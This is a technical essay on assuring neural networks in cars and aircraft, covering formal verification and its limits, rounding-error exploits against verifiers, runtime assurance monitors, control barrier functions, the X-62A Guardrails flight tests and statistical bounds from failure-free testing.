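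Real streets are still far more complex than the examples that have been verified. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, while a full-HD camera image has over six million. Describing a street also takes more variables. If a scene with a car and two pedestrians needed six, a position and a speed for each, then dividing each variable into 128 intervals would give 4.4 trillion cells. Modern methods don't have to check every cell separately and are improving quickly, so this gap may continue to shrink. But the worst case will probably always take too long to verify, because the underlying problem is NP-complete.

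### The assumptions behind a stop sign

Pictures are only one part of the world that a proof has to model. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions that typical proofs about vehicles and robots make:

- **Perception:** The system starts with a symbolic description of the world, such as the positions of all relevant obstacles, at least to within a known error.
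- **Behaviour:** The designer knows what every agent might do in each state, including other road users. The model can allow an agent several possible actions, but it must not leave any out.
- **Motion:** The designer has equations that accurately predict how each action affects quantities such as position and speed.

Their example is a car approaching a stop sign. The car is at position x, the sign is at m, and the speed is v. The car can accelerate at up to A, brake at b, and make a new decision at least every ε seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if:

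2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

This leaves just enough room to accelerate until the next decision and then brake to a stop. If the car starts with enough room to stop, engineers can prove that it never passes the sign, however many decisions it makes. At 10 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and ε = 0.1, the car may accelerate only if the sign is at least 11.4 metres away.

Each assumption can fail in the real world while the proof remains mathematically correct. If the camera software places the sign 12 metres away when it is 9 metres away, the rule allows the car to accelerate, even though it already needs 10 metres to stop. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared, a car that accelerates 11.5 metres from the sign overshoots it by almost 7 metres. Because the model contains no other road users, the proof does not cover a van reversing into the car's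 path. The taxiing proof has similar limits, since its equations assume a constant speed and leave out wind and skidding.

Fulton and colleagues think engineers should keep using proofs, partly because relying on statistical evidence alone would require an unrealistic amount of driving. To address the first assumption, they developed FOSSIL, a learning algorithm that finds safety-relevant objects by matching parts of an image to stored templates, then blocks any action that would break a formal safety rule. They demonstrated it on the Atari game *Road Runner*, whose graphics are much simpler than a real street scene, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee reliable matching.

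For the other two assumptions, they recommend that the system continually compare its model with what happens. In early experiments, a version of FOSSIL learned the effects of its own actions and produced much better safety rules than those based on the designer's assumptions. This is a good way to deal with a wrong model, but it depends on observing the world.

### Rounding errors

Many verifiers model neural networks using real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Computers usually run the networks with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each operation. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give two examples. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0 because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴. The order of operations can also change the result. With 64-bit floating-point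 numbers, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, while (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2. A verifier that calculates its bounds in the second order will exclude the result that a chip using the first order produces.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* shows that someone could exploit such errors to build a network whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier calculates. Jia and Rinard found failures in networks that were not built to deceive a verifier. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and photographs of objects, and used the verifier MIPVerify to prove robustness around individual images.

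They first darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that the network was robust around it. Within the range covered by the proof, they then found the image on which the network came closest to changing its answer. They made random changes of up to one part in five million to its pixels until the network, running on a real processor, gave a different answer. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running each network, some on an ordinary processor and some on a graphics processor. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify's proof had ruled out. The search succeeded in half of the cases that used a fast graphics method with larger rounding errors.

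These failures occur at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so ordinary camera noise would seldom cause one. Jia and Rinard reject adding a safety margin, such as proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is larger than the error, and an attacker could design a network that magnifies the error.

They prefer verifiers that widen every bound to allow for rounding, or networks that use values spaced coarsely enough to remove the error. The first option depends on exactly how the deployed computer does its arithmetic. Continental reports that researchers have built a verifier that can handle different orders of operations, though the work is not yet published. This looks like a problem that software engineers can solve, with some loss of speed.

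### After retraining

A proof applies to one set of weights, so developers need a new proof whenever they retrain the network or compress it to fit a cheaper chip.

Developers can usually run the verifier again without rewriting the properties. For the taxiing aircraft, they could keep the generator as long as the camera and runway stayed the same, and recalculate only the cells. Some researchers are trying to reuse the old proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a method for transferring proofs between a network and approximate versions of it. A system that learns continuously is harder to handle, because the verifier would have to finish each proof before the system used its new weights.

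Developers often retrain a network because it has met a situation that was missing from the old data. The old proof probably didn't cover that situation either. If the developers rerun the same queries, they may prove that the new network is safe only in the conditions that had never caused trouble.

### What a perfect verifier could not do

A verifier that could instantly answer any query about a network of any size, and model the car's processor down to the last bit, would remove the limits of scale, rounding and retraining. But someone would still have to supply the set of images, the property and the equations of motion.

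Such a verifier could prove that the car stops for every pedestrian the generator can draw, but it could not determine whether the generator can draw a woman behind an umbrella as a real camera would record her. Checking that requires photographs of real women behind umbrellas. More generally, Akinwande and colleagues write that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model of the camera and scene is faithful.

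A generator with physical latent variables can still make the observations more useful by giving engineers a list of things to measure, such as the range of lighting on the car's routes. But Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions are not enough to infer that a model is safe. Errors can also enter through the model's memory, during planning or when the system acts, and later updates can preserve them.

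### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues believe that models of the world can become good enough to support strong guarantees. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex and on the braking proofs. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
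- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that holds if the world model is right.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind could provide. The lowest level has no explicit model, and the next has a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Models that human experts have checked in full rank higher, and models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics rank above those. The taxiing generator seems to belong near the bottom.

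One proposal for self-driving cars combines a formal rulebook with a model of the scenarios in which the car will operate, including the weather, other road users and the rest of the car. Monitors would check during each journey whether the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system with fewer assumptions would take over and follow a smaller set of essential rules. This is a serious answer to the gap between the model and the world, because the guarantee no longer depends on the main model always being right, though it does depend on the monitors detecting when the model is wrong.

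Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer, in part, that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a car makes ten decisions per second and the model is wrong at most once in a million steps. An hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of safety is about 96.5 per cent. Guaranteeing a risk of at most one in a billion per hour would require a model that is wrong at most once in about 36 trillion steps. A wrong prediction need not cause a crash, so the real risk could be much lower, but the proof does not show that it is. The value of ε also has to come from outside the proof, by comparing the model with the world.

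They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This may be true of very advanced systems, but the argument does not help much with a pedestrian detector, which makes no plans. An accurate model inside an AI system could also be as hard to analyse as the system itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that interpretability and accuracy may conflict when a model has to predict people. They suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. Choosing that set is difficult. If it allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the only provably safe car may be one that crawls past every pavement. If engineers exclude that behaviour, they need evidence that people don't do it.

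Their most general answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right that tests depend on assumptions too. For example, a million safe miles would be weaker evidence if other drivers later became more aggressive around self-driving cars. But tests depend on different assumptions than a world model does. Engineers who test a car on a wet road don't need to know the equation for wet brakes, because they can measure how the car stops, but they do need to assume that future roads will be similar.

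Critics raise the more practical objection that someone has to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, including its wiring and worn brake pads. They add that even a perfect model needs accurate information about where everyone is and how fast they are moving. They also point out that car makers would have a strong commercial reason to offer a proof that their cars cannot hit anyone, yet none does. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

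Supporters reply that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, and that AI will soon do much of the work of writing proofs. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated method that extracted an algorithm for addition from a trained network and rewrote it as Python code. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. This is impressive evidence that tools can turn an opaque network into code that can be proved correct. But addition has an exact definition and doesn't depend on physical conditions such as weather, so the example avoids the problems that make it hard to prove a system safe on a street.

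*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a world model that verifiers can analyse, and keep detecting and correcting differences between the model and the agent's experience. This is still mostly a plan, although its supporters point to early work on learning models with measurable error. For the braking system, the equivalent would be to compare the generator's images with those from a camera on a real car, in the conditions where the car will drive.

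## What can formal methods contribute to a system that is also tested?

Engineers can make good use of proof without trying to prove that a whole car is safe, by applying it to the conventional code around the network, to narrow properties of the network, and to a monitor that overrides the network when its commands become dangerous. Proving properties of the monitor is the most promising of these uses, because the proof can hold however badly the network behaves. Tests have to cover the rest, above all how well the network performs on real inputs.

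### The code around the network

The car's braking code divides the distance to an object by the closing speed to get the time to impact. The division fails when the closing speed is zero, and the three tests that Level A requires for the braking decision might never include that case. A formal tool would find it because it covers every possible distance and speed. It can also prove that the code commands braking whenever a labelled pedestrian is in the lane and the time to impact is under two seconds. Aviation already has rules for using such proofs as evidence, in a supplement on formal methods that RTCA published in 2011, the same year as DO-178C.

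Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, advises designers to write high-level decisions as explicit rules, which tools can check, and to reserve neural networks for tasks such as recognising objects. The rest of the design then has to stop a network's mistakes from spreading.

### Narrow properties of the network

Engineers can state some properties exactly, such as monotonicity, which means that raising a certain input never lowers the output. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau et al., 2024) studies this property in a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. If the estimate fell as the aircraft got heavier, for example, a crew might try to land on a runway that was too short. To check, a verifier can take two copies of the network, give the second a higher aircraft weight and otherwise identical inputs,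 and search for a case where the second copy's estimate is lower.

Ducoffe and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound on the share of the input space where the property fails, rather than only whether it fails. Suppose a tool divided the space into 1,000 equal cells, proved the property in 940, found that it failed throughout 20, and could not decide the other 40. The property would then fail in between 2 and 6 per cent of the space, and splitting the undecided cells would narrow the range. The share of landings affected could be different, because aircraft might land under those conditions every day or never, and only operational data can show how often they do.

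EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and Collins Aerospace examined similar properties in a project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. They used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. Collins contributed the same kind of task to VNN-COMP. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so an error is less urgent than one in flight. EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet some key certification objectives, including those for robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle networks with many inputs.

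The bearing proofs depend on test data. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) checked each property in a region around each point of the test dataset, rather than for every possible input. This extends a test from one input to all its near neighbours. They left for future work the question of how well these local results represent the whole input space. If the dataset contains no bearings that wear out in some unusual way, the proofs don't cover such bearings either.

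Verifiers can also find faults in a network that has already been flight-tested. A team that included Boeing staff had trained a small network to steer an aircraft away from others. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions in simulation and reinforces those that earn rewards. The network had flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. In *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) then used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to look for cases in which another aircraft was at the minimum separation of 2,000 metres and the network let it come closer, although a turn could have prevented this. They found such cases at every angle they sampled.

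Liu and colleagues also defined the right response to six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, and the network gave that response throughout only one of the six. In another check, changing the inputs by 2 per cent of their scale was enough to switch the network's response from a hard left to a right turn. They think that the training simulation seldom reached these critical situations, and they suggest adding the counterexamples to the training data. Their analysis does not show how often an aircraft would get into such situations, or whether all of them could occur in flight. Still, the verifier searched regions that the simulation had rarely covered, and it found a problem that a handful of flights had not revealed.

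In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk about the work at Collins, Cofer (2023) thinks that formal methods could help support approval, even at Level A, for a small network with a few numerical inputs of known range. He excludes networks that process images, which cannot yet meet the same objectives.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers who cannot prove enough about a network can limit what it is able to do. In runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor can override a learned component during operation. A typical design repeats four steps many times a second:

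1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor uses sensor readings to calculate whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe if the command went through.
3. If it could, the switching rule lets the command through. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup.
4. The backup controller carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as full braking, until the monitor finds that it is safe to return control.

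Take a vehicle that approaches a wall at speed v. Once the monitor calls for the backup, a reaction time t passes before the brakes take effect, and the vehicle travels vt. It then decelerates at a constant rate a. It takes v/a seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, so it travels another v²/2a. The backup must therefore act before the distance d to the wall falls to:

d = vt + v²/2a

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 5 + 10 = 15 metres. At 20 metres per second, it is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The reaction time must cover every delay, including the interval between the monitor's checks.

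The formula assumes that the vehicle keeps a constant speed during the reaction time, but a faulty network might make it accelerate. If it can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the slower vehicle covers 5.25 metres in the half second and reaches 11 metres per second. It then needs 12.1 metres to stop, so the threshold rises to 17.35 metres. With this correction, the condition is the same as the rule for the car at the stop sign, which also allows for the worst acceleration before the next decision.

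Engineers then need to prove that braking from the threshold always stops the vehicle in time, and that the monitor's code applies the rule correctly. Neither proof depends on the network's weights, so the vehicle would stop before the wall even if the network output random numbers, provided the assumptions about the sensors and brakes held. Developers can also retrain the network without repeating the proofs, which avoids one of the main difficulties of verifying the network directly.

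A vehicle with a terrible network could stay safe near a wall but would keep braking and never get anywhere, so developers still have to test how well the network does its job.

Collins built such a design for the Boeing aircraft that taxis by camera. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. One uses satellite navigation, another finds the line in camera images with conventional software, and the third tracks the aircraft's acceleration. A selector chooses the most reliable estimate, and another component commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Engineers generated the selector and the command component from formal specifications, with proofs of their correctness.

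The design includes a slow command because stopping on a runway can also be hazardous. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary halts. To test the design, Collins took a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

An aircraft in flight cannot brake to a stop, so its backup has to be more elaborate. In the Collins design for collision avoidance, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each generate a route around the other aircraft. The monitor predicts where both aircraft would go and checks whether each route keeps them far enough apart, and a selector selects which route to fly. Cofer reports that Collins demonstrated the design with an intentionally defective network and with a moving storm to avoid. Any guarantee of separation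 also depends on assumptions about how the other aircraft will fly.

### Control barrier functions

Switching abruptly between two controllers can make the ride jerky. If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the vehicle has enough room, it may immediately drive the vehicle back to the threshold. Control barrier functions are a general way to restrict commands gradually as a vehicle approaches a limit.

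A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state of the system. States with h ≥ 0 make up the safe set, and h = 0 is its edge. The controller may choose any command that keeps the rate of change of h at or above −αh, where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it must not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, as long as some available command always meets the condition.

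For the vehicle and the wall, leaving out the reaction time, a suitable function is the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = d − v²/2a

If u is the vehicle's acceleration, d changes at a rate of −v, and v²/2a changes at a rate of vu/a. The condition then becomes:

−v − vu/a ≥ −αh, or u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With v = 10, a = 5 and α = 1, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
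|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 12 | 2 | −4 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 |

At 20 metres the vehicle may hold its speed but not increase it, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. The condition never requires more than full braking, so the vehicle can always meet it. A common design solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller proposed.

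Finding h is easy for the vehicle and the wall but hard for a fighter jet, whose controls have limits and whose motion takes many more variables to describe. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates h by simulating the backup manoeuvre. The system, Guardrails, repeatedly calculates what would happen if the backup took over at that moment. It finds the smallest margin to any limit during the manoeuvre and a second value that shows whether the manoeuvre ends in a safe state, then uses the lower of the two as h. For the vehicle and the wall, with full braking as the backup, this gives the same h as before.

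Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

The constant β determines how close to the limit the backup starts to take over. Suppose a driver wants to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the backup brakes at 5, and β is 0.5 per metre. When h is 10 metres, λ is less than 0.01 and the driver has almost complete control. When h is 1 metre, λ is about 0.61 and the vehicle brakes at about 2.2 metres per second squared. When h is zero, the backup has full control. Blending the commands this way avoids the optimisation problem, which would take too much computation for the aircraft model.

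### Guardrails on a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. The five flights, conducted with the Air Force's Test Pilot School, took place at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. They covered 14 test points, each a planned check of one or more limits.

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The radius of such a turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At an illustrative 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at a forbidden area must begin turning at least that far away.

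The tests covered three kinds of limit. The load on the pilot had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. In the altitude tests, the aircraft had to stay above 18,700 feet and, in one of them, below 22,700 feet. A geofence, or virtual boundary, marked airspace the aircraft was not allowed to enter. The last tests combined all three kinds.

A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the geofence, and the pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the forbidden side. In a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits in the tests that Singletary and colleagues describe, and they report success on all 14 test points.

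When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails capped the command at 4 g, but the measured load briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g. The proof had ruled out such an overshoot because the mathematical model treated the aircraft's response to a command as a simple delay, while the real controls behaved in a more complicated way. A larger margin or a better model could solve the problem. Flight tests matter even when the mathematics is sound, because they can show where the model differs from the real aircraft.

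The flights also showed how the system felt to use. The aircraft bobbed up and down near an altitude limit while the pilot pushed against it, and Guardrails began to intervene well above the floor. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep as much control as possible. Singletary also has a commercial interest in the system, as the head of a company that develops safety technology for robots.

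No learned pilot flew in these tests, although the X-62A has flown under AI control in other trials. The mathematics applies to any pilot whose commands don't change infinitely steeply as the aircraft's state changes, and an ordinary neural network meets that condition. The human pilot was also a demanding test of the guardrail. But a network might send commands that change many times a second, which could make the bobbing worse. An intervention could also put the aircraft in a state missing from the network's training data, and the network might then keep steering back towards the limit. So although the flights provide good evidence about the guardrail itself, they provide almost no evidence about how it would work with a learned pilot.

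Other researchers have tried that combination on a smaller scale. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to demonstrate a spacecraft inspection task. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning controlled the drones, with runtime assurance to keep them safe. Drones are much cheaper to lose than a fighter jet, so they are a sensible place to start.

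### What the monitor depends on

Like the stop-sign proof, a monitor depends on accurate sensors and an accurate model of the vehicle's motion. Engineers can allow for errors in either by raising the threshold. For the vehicle approaching the wall at 10 metres per second, the threshold must rise from 15 metres to 17 if the sensor reads 2 metres too long, or to 21.7 if wet brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared. But they can choose the right margin only if they have measured the sensor and the brakes in the conditions where the vehicle will drive. The Guardrails model left out wind and treated the aircraft as a single point, and the load tests showed one effect of such simplifications.

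The monitor also enforces only the limits that someone thought to include. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, used a hazard analysis to find these limits for a neural-network autopilot that flies in formation. They started from the accidents to be prevented and derived the constraints the monitor should enforce. Such an analysis makes omissions less likely but cannot rule them out. During some of the Guardrails flights, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

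In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue that analysing the network in isolation is not enough. They say engineers also have to connect its accuracy, robustness and training data to the hazards of the whole aircraft.

Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers can build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network, and this is the hardest problem for a pedestrian detector. Engineers can do this for the taxiing aircraft because satellite navigation measures its position without a camera. But a monitor that has to detect a pedestrian the network missed would need to recognise pedestrians, so it would probably be another neural network with the same problems.

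A car could instead use radar or a laser scanner to brake for any solid object in its path, without identifying it. This makes the monitor simpler, but the car may brake hard for a cardboard box with a lorry close behind, and it won't recognise that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. Engineers can prove that the car brakes whenever the sensor reports an object, but they have to collect data on real roads to find out how often it would brake for a box or fail to detect a person.

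## How much can test data prove?

Suppose testers move a dummy into a car's path 300 times and the car brakes every time. A car that missed one dummy in ten would almost certainly have failed at least once, but a car that missed one in a thousand could easily pass all 300 tests. The lowest failure rate that tests can support depends on how many there are and how closely they match the conditions in which people will use the car.

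### The bound for tests without a failure

Let p be the probability that the car fails a single test. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in another, the car passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A car that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

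p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With it, 300 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim of at most 0.1 per cent. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set how far a car must drive without hazardous behaviour.

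This bound is stated "at 95 per cent confidence", which means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the car is 95 per cent likely to be good enough. If a company submitted 100 designs whose failure rates were all exactly at the bound, about five would pass, and those five would be no safer than the rest.

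### Three billion hours and 275 million miles

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the formula requires about three billion hours without a failure. One vehicle running day and night would need 340,000 years. Ten thousand vehicles would need 34 years, during which nobody could change the software.

Human drivers set an easier target. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years. Other questions need different distances:

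| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

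The last row of the table is so much higher than the first because the test has to include enough deaths to distinguish a rate of 0.87 per 100 million miles from 1.09. It also has to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If a 50 per cent chance is enough, the distance for deaths falls to 5 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are common enough for a fleet to measure their rates within months or years.

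*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that billion-mile estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula. It also matters little for the 5-billion-mile figure, because a fleet with the assumed death rate would have about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal approximation to be reasonable.

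Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and its successor, Waymo, had passed 20 million by 2020. Large fleets in service can produce useful crash statistics, but a company cannot use miles driven after a release to justify that release.

### Shortcuts that don't work

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, made the same argument about aircraft software more than twenty years before Kalra and Paddock. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They then examined two ways to shorten the wait.

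One approach was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after its programmers had removed one bug to 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

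Redundant sensors can reduce the testing a car needs if their failures are independent. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. Testers can support each figure with 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the sensors fail independently, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters. But heavy rain may impair both at once. To show directly that they fail together no more than once in 100 million encounters, testers would need 300 million encounters without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of a program. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

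They found an exception for systems that make very few decisions and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check the target in about 16 months. The exception doesn't cover a camera network in a car, which processes many images every second.

Testing can support less demanding targets. To support a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, 100 vehicles need to run without failure for 300 hours each, which is less than two weeks of continuous running. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) defends quantifying software reliability and shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts it will always be practical. This is compatible with Littlewood's view, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels engineers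 can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

### Tests that don't resemble use

These figures hold only if the tests are independent and run under the same conditions as later use. Both assumptions often fail for learned components. If testers take 10,000 video frames of ten pedestrians and the network detects a person in every frame, they have something closer to ten tests than 10,000, because successive frames are nearly identical. The upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent for n = 10, compared with 0.03 per cent for n = 10,000.

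A mismatch in conditions can do as much damage, and collecting more of the same data does not help. Suppose a network misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 4 per cent in fog, and that 5 per cent of the test images show fog. The test will give an error rate of about:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%

The company then sells the car in a coastal region where 30 per cent of the driving takes place in fog:

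0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 4% = 1.27%

The network has not changed, but it now misses more than four times as many people. With a million test images, the statistical uncertainty in the first figure would be only about 0.01 percentage points either way, but the figure would still describe a region where the company doesn't sell the car. The National Academies committee notes that most learning theory assumes a single, unchanging distribution of inputs and breaks down when the distribution changes, as it inevitably does in real applications.

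### Testing by scenario

If testers measure the error rate separately in clear weather and fog, they can calculate the overall rate for any mixture of the two. With those separate rates, the company could have calculated the 1.27 per cent before selling the car, if it had known how often the coast was foggy.

Testers who don't know the mixture of scenarios can require the same limit in every one. Suppose they want to show, with 95 per cent confidence overall, that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent in each of ten scenarios. An unsafe car has ten chances to pass a scenario by luck, so they should allow each scenario a 0.5 per cent chance of error instead of 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.005 is −5.3, so each scenario needs 5,300 tests without a failure. The limit then holds for any mixture of the ten, as long as the tests in each scenario resemble real cases of it. Tests in thin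 mist, for example, would not count as evidence about dense fog.

The guarantee does not cover an eleventh scenario that nobody listed. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes a safety standard that requires developers to show, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. The failure-free bound can help developers estimate this risk. If 3,000 randomly chosen journeys contain only listed scenarios, developers can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of such journeys contain an unlisted one. They should count that 0.1 per cent as possible failures, because the car might fail every time it meets an unlisted scenario.

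Scenario testing is popular because it concentrates on high-risk situations instead of hours of empty motorway. But *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) finds that neither scenario testing nor mileage testing is always better, and that developers of scenario tests still lack sound rules for when to stop and how to estimate the remaining risk. One reason is probably that ordinary driving also samples situations that the scenarios leave out, in proportion to how often they occur.

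### Covering the combinations

Fog may be harmless by day but dangerous at night. With four factors and three values for each, there are 81 combinations, and every further factor triples the number. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every pair of values at least once. For four factors, nine tests are enough:

| Weather | Light | Clothing | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Day | Light | Standing |
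| Clear | Dusk | Dark | Walking |
| Clear | Night | Reflective | Running |
| Rain | Day | Dark | Running |
| Rain | Dusk | Reflective | Standing |
| Rain | Night | Light | Walking |
| Fog | Day | Reflective | Walking |
| Fog | Dusk | Light | Running |
| Fog | Night | Dark | Standing |

Any two columns of the table contain all nine pairs of their values. The method is guaranteed to find any fault that a single pair always triggers. It can miss a fault that needs three values, such as rain, night and dark clothing, because no row combines them.

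Ordinary software usually gives the same result whenever the relevant conditions recur, so developers learn a lot from one test per pair. But a neural network might detect 96 out of 100 pedestrians in fog, and a single test would probably involve one of the 96. Full coverage therefore doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate. Coverage also depends on the list of factors, which in this table omits umbrellas. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found combinatorial methods have no systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful.

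Other measures of coverage start from recorded traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from one dataset and showed that, under certain conditions, they could cover 100 per cent of its relevant content. That figure measures only how well the scenarios represent the recordings, and the paper leaves to future research how well the recordings represent the world.

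### Adding what engineers already know

The failure-free formula does not distinguish between a car whose designers have proved its emergency monitor correct and one with no such proof. Bayesian inference can take the difference into account. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as test results come in. But with few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior.

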